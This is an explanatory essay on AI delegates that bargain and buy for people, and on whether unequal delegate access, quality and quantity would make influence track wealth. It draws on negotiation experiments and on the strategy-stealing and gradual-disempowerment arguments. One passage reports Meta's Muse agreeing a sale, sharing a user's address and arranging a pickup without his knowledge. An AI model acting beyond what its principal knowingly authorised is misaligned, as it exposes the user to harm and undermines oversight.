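# AI delegates and unequal influence: who would be represented and who would be left out

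## What is an AI delegate, and why might a person's influence depend on having one?

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts for a particular person or organisation, for example by negotiating, buying, applying or voting on their behalf. Most research papers call them "agents" or "representatives". Interest in delegates comes partly from their convenience and partly from a worry about power. If AI systems come to do most of a society's work and make most of its decisions, people may keep a say mainly through their delegates. Influence here means the power to affect what happens, and where people compete for it, each person's influence is a share of the total.

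For example, a tenant pays $1,500 a month and her landlord wants $1,620. The landlord's delegate sends the tenant's delegate a notice and a list of more expensive flats nearby. The tenant's delegate has access to her lease, her bank balance and two years of messages about a faulty boiler. It answers with cheaper listings, offers a longer lease in exchange for a smaller rise, and asks for the boiler repair in writing. After a few rounds, the delegates settle on $1,560, a two-year term and a plumber's visit on Thursday, and each reports back to the person it represents.

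A principal is the person or organisation a delegate acts for, so the tenant and the landlord are each the principal of their own delegate. The tenant's delegate is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what she wants, whether or not it succeeds. An intent-aligned delegate may bargain badly and settle at $1,560 when the landlord would have taken $1,530. It may also tie her to the flat for two years because she never mentioned that she was thinking of moving in with her sister. A delegate that bargains well but steers her towards flats its own maker advertises is not intent-aligned.

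An AI delegate is handicapped when it knows little about its principal, the person it represents. In *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and a Claude delegate then traded a book for each of them. Given any two books from a list of ten, the delegate and its principal agreed on the better one 61% of the time. Anthropic thought this was surprisingly good for such a short chat, though random guessing would give 50%. The delegates traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they were trading for.

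As of late 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, offers a delegate called Muse that books, buys and negotiates for its users (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). A retired man in Houston told NPR that he had used Muse to cancel one subscription by phone and bargain another down, saving about $500 a year (*AI agents can save you money*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers similar delegates called Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, connects to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user has left, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

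### How a delegate differs from a tool

An AI delegate takes a goal and chooses the steps itself, including some that the person it acts for might have refused, whereas a tool waits for each instruction. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Matt Robb let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing within days of its launch. Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. Meta began an investigation, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or had used an authorisation that Robb had already given.

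This freedom also makes a delegate useful, since one that needs checking at every step saves its principal little effort. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a paper on persistent personal agents, sets the goal of reducing the effort left to users, provided that they can still set and revise their goals and choose which decisions to hand over. Its proposed index includes the burden of oversight, the value a delegate delivers and the cost of running it.

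A principal can also run many delegates at once. The tenant could approach forty landlords in one evening, which she could not do with a search engine, however skilled she was. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) compares this to directing a distributed workforce and gives it as one reason why AI delegates will not simply repeat earlier gaps in access to technology.

A person's influence may also depend on having a delegate because delegates deal with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they would like to sell and buy. Their delegates then posted listings, made offers and closed deals among themselves without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. A poor tool usually wastes its owner's time or produces worse results, but when a poor delegate faces a good one,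 part of what its principal loses goes to the other side.

### Why influence might come to depend on delegates

The main argument that a person's influence might come to depend on having a delegate is the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people now keep these systems roughly in line with what they want partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems need them. Labour has taken around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work depends on their cooperation. If AI does the work, the systems need people less and people lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plots against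 them. Deliberate control weakens too, because people without wages have less to spend and a state that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to them. In the milder version, people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the worst, they cannot meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Competition is pushing people out of decisions, because firms that keep people in charge of every decision lose ground to firms that do not. Rules that hold AI back sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. Delegates appear among their remedies because a delegate could advocate for a person "with high fidelity" and also keep up with the competition. The proposal takes up one line in a list that also contains better democratic processes and forecasting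 tools, and they warn that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts much more weight on the idea. His May 2025 post, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, discusses this thesis and the related fear that most people will lose power because their labour has lost its value. He wrote that if every human had "a competitive and aligned AI representative", this "would resolve most of these concerns". This representative would pursue its principal's interests directly, for instance by investing their savings as shrewdly as anyone else's. It would also warn the principal, for example, that a company is slipping out of its shareholders' control, that a democracy is slipping out of its voters' control, or that the principal is about to make a mistake by their own standards.

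The claim depends on several conditions. The delegates must be competitive, so Greenblatt wants AI companies to release models more often, to keep the public's delegates from trailing far behind the systems that companies use internally. They must be aligned with the individual user, so he proposes requiring companies to let outside firms customise their models in depth and compete over whose version serves its user best. Everyone must have a delegate before they lose power, and he is unsure that good ones would arrive in time, though he thinks people could speed them up. Some further safeguard must stop delegates from helping anyone build a bioweapon.

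He says he wrote the post in about an hour and a half and considers misaligned AI the more serious danger. The post is best read as a clear conjecture. In one of the replies, Kulveit asked whether states and corporations would also have representatives, and how much stronger theirs would be.

### Availability, quality and quantity

"Every human" and "competitive" are demanding conditions that can go unmet in many ways. Sharp and colleagues use the term agentic inequality for the differences in power and results that arise from differences in the AI agents people can get or have. Their framework has three dimensions: how easily people can get agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have.

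*Availability* is whether a person can use even one delegate, and it has two layers. Structural availability is whether a delegate is offered to that person at all, given what companies sell, what the law permits and what the local infrastructure can support. Accessibility is whether the person can use it in practice, given its price, its languages and the skill it requires. For example, OpenAI first released Dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans in eligible markets. People outside those markets lacked structural availability, and people inside them who could not afford the $100 subscription lacked accessibility. Some people also decline to use delegates for ethical or practical reasons, and Sharp and colleagues do not count that choice as a barrier.

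*Quality* covers a delegate's core intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition and use of tools, meaning its ability to work with outside systems such as databases and payment services. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Intelligence limits how hard a task the delegate can take on, and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. Gaps in the two may not close at the same time, since a cheap delegate may become intelligent enough for most purposes while a bank or booking platform still refuses it access. Quality can also affect the price a delegate gets. In parallel runs of Anthropic's market, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, sold the same ruby for $35.

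*Quantity* is the number of delegates a person or organisation can run. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Private users are far behind. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, noted that when OpenAI introduced Dots in September, the ability to control several at once was still to come.

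The number of delegates matters less than it seems to, however. Similar delegates tend to produce overlapping work, so the gain from adding more can fall sharply, whereas a varied team can outperform a single stronger system. Somebody also has to use the results. Even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. This favours whoever already has staff, skills and time.

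Sharp and colleagues do not treat a widening gap as inevitable. A delegate that fills in forms and claims benefits without being asked would most help people who now can't get through the paperwork. But these people would probably also rely on it more, because they have fewer alternatives, and would suffer more when it failed.

### Equal, proportional and concentrated influence

Even if everyone had a delegate, influence could be distributed in very different ways. Under equal influence, each person has the same share regardless of what they own, as in an election with one vote each. Under proportional influence, a person's share of influence equals their share of resources such as money and compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems). Influence can also be more concentrated than resources, so that the rich hold a larger share of influence than of wealth.

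A simple formula covers all of these. In it, each person's influence equals their resources raised to some power *a*, divided by the sum of that quantity for everyone. The table applies it to three people who own 60%, 30% and 10% of the resources.

| Share of resources | Equal influence (*a* = 0) | Proportional influence (*a* = 1) | More concentrated (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 60% | 78% |
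| 30% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 33% | 10% | 2% |

Greenblatt's proposal is proportional. He thinks the problem would be mostly solved if delegates helped people wield the power they currently have, which would protect existing shares of influence without making them more equal. Another reader of his post raised this difficulty, asking what a delegate could do for a labourer who can't compete with robots and has nothing to bargain with.

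Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wants room for both equal and proportional influence. In his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines a lorry's delegate paying the residents of a street for the right to drive diesel fumes past a child with asthma, or taking another route if that is cheaper. Willingness to pay settles such cases, and he concedes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute simply because he needs the cash. For community values, he would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth. The two kinds of case are hard to separate, even in his essay. He says equal votes should decide a neighbourhood's character, then lets a developer put up an ugly building there if the residents' price is low enough.

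Influence could become more concentrated than wealth if money buys better delegates and more of them, and the gains they win pay for even better ones. A landlord with four hundred flats can spread the cost of an excellent delegate over four hundred leases, while a tenant has only one. But if a cheap delegate does nearly as well as the best, which Sharp and colleagues think possible for basic uses, then *a* falls below 1 and influence is spread more evenly than wealth.

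Giving people equal AI delegates would not give them equal influence. If a tenant and a landlord had identical delegates, the landlord could still leave a flat empty for two months more easily than the tenant could go without a home. Identical delegates would not even be enough to make influence proportional to resources. That also depends on what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that any plan one party could use to gain influence has an equivalent that others with similar resources could use.

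## If all delegates were equally good, would influence follow wealth and computing power?

The case for proportional influence rests on a theorem by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. Her paper *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* considers games in which several players each choose an action and the rules divide a fixed total among them, so one player's gain is the others' loss. The games are symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on the actions chosen, not on who the players are. Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, and knows how everyone else will play, it can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average.

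The proof works by copying strategies. Suppose there are 100 players, with 99 in a coalition and one outside it, so that *k* is 100. Each of the 99 uses the same strategy as the outsider. If the outsider chooses at random, each of them independently chooses at random with the same odds. All 100 players are then playing the same way in a symmetric game, so each expects one hundredth of the total and the coalition expects 99%.

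This protects only the larger side. Taylor also describes a game in which each player picks a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and the players who picked the most popular number split the prize. A coalition with just over half the players draws a number at random, and all its members pick it. Each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing that number, so the outsiders together expect at most 0.1% of the prize, even though they are nearly half the players, follow the same rules and are just as clever.

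We can apply this to wealth by treating every thousand euros as one player. A rich person is then a large coalition that always acts together. If the owners of most of the money act together, the theorem guarantees them roughly their proportional share and does not limit what they might get, but it guarantees nothing to everyone else.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applies this result outside games. He imagines that an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control 99%. If the humans form 99 groups and each gathers influence as effectively as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence. This works only if each group can match any plan the AI uses, which is the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence must also be flexible, meaning its holders can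 decide later how to use it, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

Making money is the easiest kind of plan to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does and put the money in a different bank account. Other plans are harder to copy. Someone may gain influence by helping people who share their values, but this works best when those values are common, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the other way round. Obscure parliamentary rules may also happen to favour one side. Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption, but he treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build AI that pursues their goals, which would no longer be a problem if everyone had an equally good, intent-aligned delegate.

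Christiano was writing about humans competing with unaligned AI, so applying his argument to rich and poor people extends it. Greenblatt partly does this when he writes that people with good delegates could "strategy steal effectively", giving investing as an example. This is plausible for a saver who wants the same rate of return as a billionaire, since both can buy the same shares.

The extension has a weak point. In Christiano's example, the side with more resources copies the side with less by splitting itself into smaller groups. A poor person has to copy someone much richer, and many plans don't work on a smaller scale. Someone with a billion euros can buy control of a company and replace its managers. Someone with a few thousand euros can buy shares in the same company and will earn the same return on each share, but won't gain the same influence over who runs it.

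### The contest formula

Economists have a formula for how a contest turns resources into shares, and the table at the end of the previous section used it. It bears the name of Gordon Tullock, who applied it to people competing for favours from the government. If party *i* commits resources x<sub>i</sub> to the contest, then

share of party *i* = x<sub>i</sub><sup>r</sup> / (x<sub>1</sub><sup>r</sup> + x<sub>2</sub><sup>r</sup> + … + x<sub>n</sub><sup>r</sup>)

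Economists write *r* for the exponent, which the earlier table called *a*. They use such functions to study tournaments, conflict and sports as well as lobbying, and can derive Tullock's form in four ways, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in a review. The formula usually gives each party's chance of winning a single prize. Dickson and colleagues point out that many prizes, such as public funds, can be divided, in which case the formula gives each party's share. Influence involves both kinds of prize, since only one candidate can win a seat but many people can own parts of a company.

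Suppose one party commits resources of 1 and another commits 9.

| *r* | Calculation for the smaller party | Smaller party's share | Larger party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 3) | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 / (1 + 9) | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 / (1 + 81) | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Influence is proportional to resources when *r* is 1. When *r* is 2, someone with nine times the resources of another has 81 times the influence. When *r* is 0.5, they have only three times the influence.

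The trick in Taylor's proof also gives a good reason to expect *r* to be close to 1. If *r* were 0.5, a party with 9 facing a party with 1 could split its resources among nine delegates that act as separate parties with 1 each. It would then control nine of ten equal parties and get 90%. If *r* were 2, small parties would have a reason to pool. Nine people with 1 each, facing one person with 9, would get 10% between them if they acted separately, but 50%, their share of the resources, if they pooled. So when everyone can split and pool freely, influence moves back towards being proportional to resources.

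Whether it gets there depends on what stops people from splitting or pooling.

### What could push *r* up or down

Per-person rules and limited human attention make it hard for one person to act as many. A billionaire gets one vote, and a clinic that offers one appointment per patient will not offer her more. AI delegates weaken some of these limits. One person could have hundreds of them comment on a planning application, each under a different name, and a council that wants to keep one voice per resident would have to check who is behind each comment.

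Diminishing returns also push *r* down where they apply. The best investments can absorb only so much money, and the hundredth advertisement persuades fewer people than the first. But they help the poor only if the rich can't spend the rest of their money elsewhere. For example, a person who has run out of good investments in one city can buy in another.

Pooling is hard because people have to find each other, agree on a goal and trust whoever holds the money. Some pools already work well, such as index funds, which let someone with €500 earn roughly the same percentage return on large listed companies as someone with €500 million. But savers in a fund usually hand their votes to the fund's managers, so they don't get proportional influence over the companies. Delegates might make it much easier for people to agree and act together, though companies have had much longer to get good at this.

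Economies of scale push *r* up. Researching an investment costs about the same whether a person puts in €10,000 or €10 million, so thorough research pays only for the larger investor. Equal delegates would narrow this gap, since the small investor's delegate could do the same research cheaply. They would do less about investments open only to the rich, such as stakes in private companies that accept only large sums, or about the power that comes with a controlling stake.

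According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the wealth of billionaires and people with more than a hundred million has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the poorer half of the world. This doesn't establish that *r* is already above 1, because part of the gap has nothing to do with better investments. Someone with a billion euros can live extravagantly and still reinvest most of the income, whereas someone with very little spends nearly all of it. The figure shows that wealth is becoming more concentrated at the top, but we can't tell from it how much a better delegate or a larger stake contributed.

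Small departures of *r* from 1 matter a great deal if each contest determines the resources people bring to the next. Suppose the parties with 1 and 9 start each round with resources equal to their shares from the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the smaller party keeps its 10% forever. If *r* is 1.2, its share falls to 6.7% after one round and 0.4% after five. If *r* is 0.8, its share grows to 33% after five rounds. Real influence doesn't change hands completely in each round, so the drift would be slower, but proportional influence still lasts only if *r* averages almost exactly 1 over time.

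### What proportional influence would look like today

Influence proportional to wealth would be very unequal. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest 10% of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth and the poorest half own 2%, which leaves 23% for the 40% in between. The following table applies the contest formula to these groups, assuming everyone within a group is equally rich.

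| Group | Influence if *r* = 0.5 | Influence if *r* = 1 | Influence if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 40% | 75% | 97.7% |
| Middle 40% | 45% | 23% | 2.3% |
| Poorest 50% | 15% | 2% | 0.01% |

Even when *r* is 0.5, the poorest half of the world has less than a third of the influence it would have if everyone counted equally.

The differences between individuals are larger still. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the richest 0.001%, a little under 60,000 people, have an average fortune of almost €1 billion, while a person in the poorest half owns about €6,500. If influence were proportional to wealth, one person with that average fortune would have as much influence as about 150,000 people from the poorest half. The richest 0.001% have increased their share of the world's wealth from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6%.

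The top 1% of US households owned $55.0 trillion in early 2026, while the poorer half owned $4.15 trillion, according to *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), two series in FRED, the Federal Reserve's public database. The poorer half contains fifty times as many households, so the average household in the top 1% owns about 660 times as much as the average household in the poorer half.

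These figures measure wealth but not compute. If people can rent compute at a market price, wealth is a reasonable proxy for access to compute. But if the companies that own the compute keep the best of it for themselves, their owners and managers have more influence than their wealth suggests.

Wealth also doesn't determine all influence. Each adult has one vote regardless of wealth, and a delegate that explains a ballot or spots a harmful bill strengthens that influence. But money affects politics too. The World Inequality Lab finds that the richest 10% of citizens in France and South Korea provide most of the political donations.

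### Why today's shares might not last

Even if *r* were exactly 1, the distribution of influence would stay the same only if everyone's resources kept their relative value. For most people, the main resource is their ability to work, which wealth statistics don't count. A thirty-year-old nurse with €6,500 in savings and a salary of €35,000 a year can expect to earn about €1.2 million over the next 35 years. If AI came to do her job for less, her measured wealth would not change that day, but she would lose nearly all the money she could have spent, saved or given away. Someone who owns €1.2 million of shares would still have them, and they might well be worth more because companies no longer had to pay nurses.

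According to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the poorest half of the world receives 8% of all income and the richest 10% receive 53%. If wages disappeared and all income were distributed in proportion to wealth, the share of the poorest half would fall to 2% and the share of the richest 10% would rise to 75%. This is a rough calculation, since it assumes that every euro of wealth earns the same return and that governments don't step in.

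The fall could be steeper, because poorer people tend to own things like a car or the home they live in, which pay no dividend when AI makes companies more profitable. In the United States, the poorer half of households has 2.5% of all wealth, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), but only 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

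Rising share prices are already moving wealth in this direction. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reported that shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025. The rally in AI stocks has made their owners richer. Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) found that the top 1% owned 31.7% of the country's wealth, the highest share since the Second World War, mainly because of three straight years of strong stock market gains. A crash would reverse some of this and hurt the rich most.

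*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that capital, resources and control over AI will become overwhelmingly more important than people, and that social mobility will stop because AI will outdo even the most talented humans. Today, someone born with nothing can gain influence by becoming an unusually good surgeon or engineer. If that path closes, people can only build on what they already own. Drago and Laine think this is avoidable and propose policies to keep people economically relevant.

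*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario in which inequality could first balloon, since shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude compared with everything else. The economy could then grow spectacularly while the distribution of wealth stayed roughly fixed. People who entered this period without capital would remain poor forever, at least compared with everyone else. Nobody could catch up in this scenario because influence would stay exactly proportional to wealth.

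### Would income from capital still reach people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the thesis, replies that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners, and very capable AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because people can quickly make more compute. If the wages stay high, governments could tax them at more than half and give the money to people.

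In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour and the parents' values direct it. He thinks human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI for almost every job, but that this need not make human values uncompetitive. People could all have AI assistants that earn money for them and protect them, and could then use the resources however they liked.

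The guard works for the parents because they can pay him. This is also the weakest point of the reply about capital. Even according to the notes, "a small fraction" of humans would continue to own capital, and the dynamics "strongly point towards" a concentration of economic power among humans. So the reply is a good answer to the fear that humans as a whole would lose everything to AI, but it doesn't reassure a nurse with €6,500, whose excellent delegate would have very little to invest.

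The outcome therefore depends on whether governments would redistribute the income. They can do so effectively: the World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and transfers consistently cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe, North America and Oceania. But it also finds that effective income tax rates rise for most of the population and then fall sharply for billionaires, who would own most of an automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state would keep looking after its citizens once it no longer needed their work. The notes' author is more hopeful, accepting that many of the problems of overseeing an AI-run state are real but thinking that giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could fix them.

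Greenblatt thinks redistribution and preserving democracy are good, but that working on them now is probably less useful than working on delegates. This ranking is questionable if wages are at risk, because a delegate can do little for someone with nothing to bargain with. But good delegates might help voters demand redistribution while they still have the power to get it.

### When equal delegates serve people unequally

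In the argument so far, two people with the same resources and the same delegate have the same influence. Some of the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail would make their influence unequal, because the people themselves differ.

People with equally good delegates would still differ in how well they can judge a plan. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his ideas, argued that users will make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist. One of these mistakes is failing to understand a subtle plan, and a delegate that defers to its user can't copy a plan the user would reject. Suppose two cleaners have the same savings and identical delegates, and both delegates suggest moving the money from a bank account into a mix of funds. One cleaner has a sister who works in a bank and says the plan is sensible, so that cleaner accepts. The other has heard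 of people losing everything and refuses. Within twenty years, one may have much more money than the other.

Christiano replied that the delegate he had in mind would not need its user to understand each step. The user could give it an instruction as broad as making money while leaving the user in control, or gathering influence for the user to use later. The delegate would then aim at what the user would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say when asked. Dai thought that Christiano's earlier writings described something much narrower, such as an AI that takes the actions its user would approve of, and that the argument switched between the two. A delegate with broad instructions is more competitive but harder to trust than one with narrow instructions.

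Another participant in the discussion, Issa Rice, listed a distinction between understanding a plan and evaluating it. A person understands a plan if they can follow the reasoning themselves. They can evaluate it if they have some procedure, perhaps with help from other AI systems, for deciding whether it is good. The second cleaner might never understand portfolio theory but could ask three unrelated AI systems whether the advice is sound. This would narrow the gap if she knew to ask and trusted the answers. A wealthy person can do the same and also pay a human adviser to check.

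A reader of Greenblatt's post thinks that most people will already have lost their power by the time delegates are so good that the user's skill no longer matters. Until then, people with skill, money and spare attention will get more out of delegates and use the advantage to entrench themselves. This argument assumes that the powerful act largely together. Another reader answered that they are many groups with conflicting aims, and that some of them would want to keep the system open.

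People who can't judge well are also easier to mislead. Christiano worries that someone could get around a delegate that serves "whatever Paul wants" by changing what Paul wants, so that the delegate faithfully pursues the wrong goal. He also worries that people could hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Saving, spending and scruples

People also differ in how much they care about the distant future, or can afford to. Christiano again uses the example of the AI with 1% of resources. If it spends everything on influencing the future while humans spend a tenth of what they have, it could end up with about 10% of the influence. He thinks this would be a one-time advantage, which a majority might undo by taxing savers. Dai objected that losing a large part of the future even once would be a terrible loss.

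Rich people's advantage over poor people would grow over time, because poorer people spend most of what they have on rent and food every month, however much they care about the future. Suppose two people have wealth of 1 and 9, and their identical delegates each earn 5% a year. If the poorer person spends the whole return, while the richer one spends a tenth of theirs and reinvests the rest, the poorer person's share of their combined wealth falls from 10% to under 3% after thirty years.

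In the contest formula, *r* could still be 1 here, but *x*, the resources each person can commit, changes. Influence would be proportional to what people have left after paying their living expenses, so proportional influence is less reassuring than it sounds.

Finally, some values put those who hold them at a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and nobody who wanted the galaxy for something else would do that. In his milder examples, a person may refuse to lie or cheat, stop to think about whether a plan is right, or have to protect somebody frail. Less careful agents may win even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

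Suppose two people are selling the same model of car with the same gearbox fault. One tells her delegate to mention the fault, and the other tells his to mention it only if a buyer asks. He will probably get more for his car. Similarly, a renter who wants to sleep on every decision may lose a flat to someone whose delegate can sign at once. Neither difference has much to do with wealth, so influence would at first move between people with similar resources. But if gains build on each other, people who care least about how they win will gradually become a larger share of the rich.

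Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race, in which both sides would be better off with fewer weapons and could agree to have fewer. Such an agreement doesn't work with someone who likes the race. The usual answer is to restrict the competition, but he finds this frightening at the scale of a civilisation because it could make the world oppressive or stagnant. Restrictions are more familiar in everyday markets. If the law required every seller's delegate to disclose known faults, the first seller would lose nothing by being honest. It is harder to imagine a law that would stop a person from losing out because she spends her evenings and savings looking after her father.

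## What does a person lose when the other side's delegate is stronger?

Suppose a second-hand lamp is worth $30 to a buyer and $10 to its owner. Any price between $10 and $30 leaves both of them better off, and the surplus, the total gain from the deal, is $20. The price decides how they divide it:

price = seller's value + seller's share × surplus

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. If their delegates bargain equally well, they might agree on $20, and each person gains $10. If the seller's delegate is better and takes 70% of the $20 surplus, the price is $10 + 0.7 × $20 = $24, so the seller gains $14 and the buyer $6. The buyer pays 20% more for the lamp, but her gain from the deal falls by 40%. Most experiments report prices, so a small percentage change in their results can mean a much larger percentage loss in a person's gain.

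The price also depends on each side's fallback, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. Suppose a shop sells the same lamp for $22. The buyer won't pay the owner more than that, so they now bargain over a price between $10 and $22, and the surplus is only $12. With equally good delegates the price is $16, and with the stronger seller it is $18.40. The seller's better delegate costs the buyer $2.40 instead of $4, because she can go to the shop. People with few alternatives lose more to a skilled opponent, so one way a delegate can help its principal is by finding alternatives like the shop.

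In this model, a more skilled delegate can't leave the other side worse off than having no deal, because the other side's delegate can always refuse. But real delegates sometimes accept deals that are worse than no deal for the people they represent, and sometimes fail to reach deals that both sides would have liked.

### How much of the surplus a stronger delegate takes

Anthropic measured the effect with real belongings in *Project Deal*, an office market in which delegates traded for 69 of its employees. It ran the market in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Each employee received $100 to spend and could tell Claude their prices and how their delegate should behave. Anthropic ran four copies of the market side by side. In two of them, everyone's delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of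 getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and they learned how the markets differed only after answering a survey. Without random assignment, people with better things to sell might have ended up with the better model.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so having Haiku cost a person roughly an eighth of that on each deal. For the 44 items sold in both mixed markets, through Haiku in one and Opus in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One person bought the same broken folding bike from the same colleague for $38 when Haiku was selling it and for $65 when Opus was.

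These figures cover only completed deals, and the delegates chose which deals to pursue. If Opus was better at spotting good deals, the price gap overstates its skill at haggling, though the person it represented gained either way.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar gaps among older models in a simulated market. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, cars and property, and drew 50 for the tests. The seller's delegate knew an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's delegate knew the retail price and had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each of the nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

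The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was buying, its discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, but when it was selling, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better deals both as buyers and as sellers.

To estimate what a weak delegate costs, Zhu and colleagues compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models were bargaining. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, bargaining against itself. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline. Weak sellers facing it received 7% to 14% less, with an average of 9.5%. The sellers' losses are larger as a share of profit. With the average loss, a shop that buys a laptop for $800 and usually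 sells it for $1,000 would get $905, which cuts its profit from $200 to $105. The average sale in these 39 cases was worth over $1 million because the products included property, so a few buildings probably dominate the percentages.

Liang and Xu (2026) designed the game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, so they could measure each side's share of the surplus directly. A seller's delegate and a buyer's delegate negotiate how many units to order and how much to pay for them. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high or low. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one set, they matched GPT-5.2, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, with the smaller GPT-5-mini.

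| Buyer's delegate | Seller's delegate | Buyer's share of surplus | Seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |

Upgrading helps whichever model the other side uses. A seller who upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gains 7 points against a buyer with GPT-5-mini and 14 points against a buyer with GPT-5.2. A buyer who makes the same upgrade gains 10 points or 3 points, depending on the seller's model. On average, the seller's choice of model made more difference than the buyer's, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. In *Project Deal*, the two effects were almost the same size.

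### When the more capable model bargains worse

A model that does better at most things doesn't always bargain better. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models in a game much like the lamp example, with an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games as a seller and 120 as a buyer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get the larger share in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini get similar scores on general tests of reasoning, but mini bargained much worse.

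Liang and Xu found the same when they had the three companies' flagship models bargain with each other. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two. Gemini 3 Pro got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. A larger model reliably won a larger share only against a smaller model from the same company.

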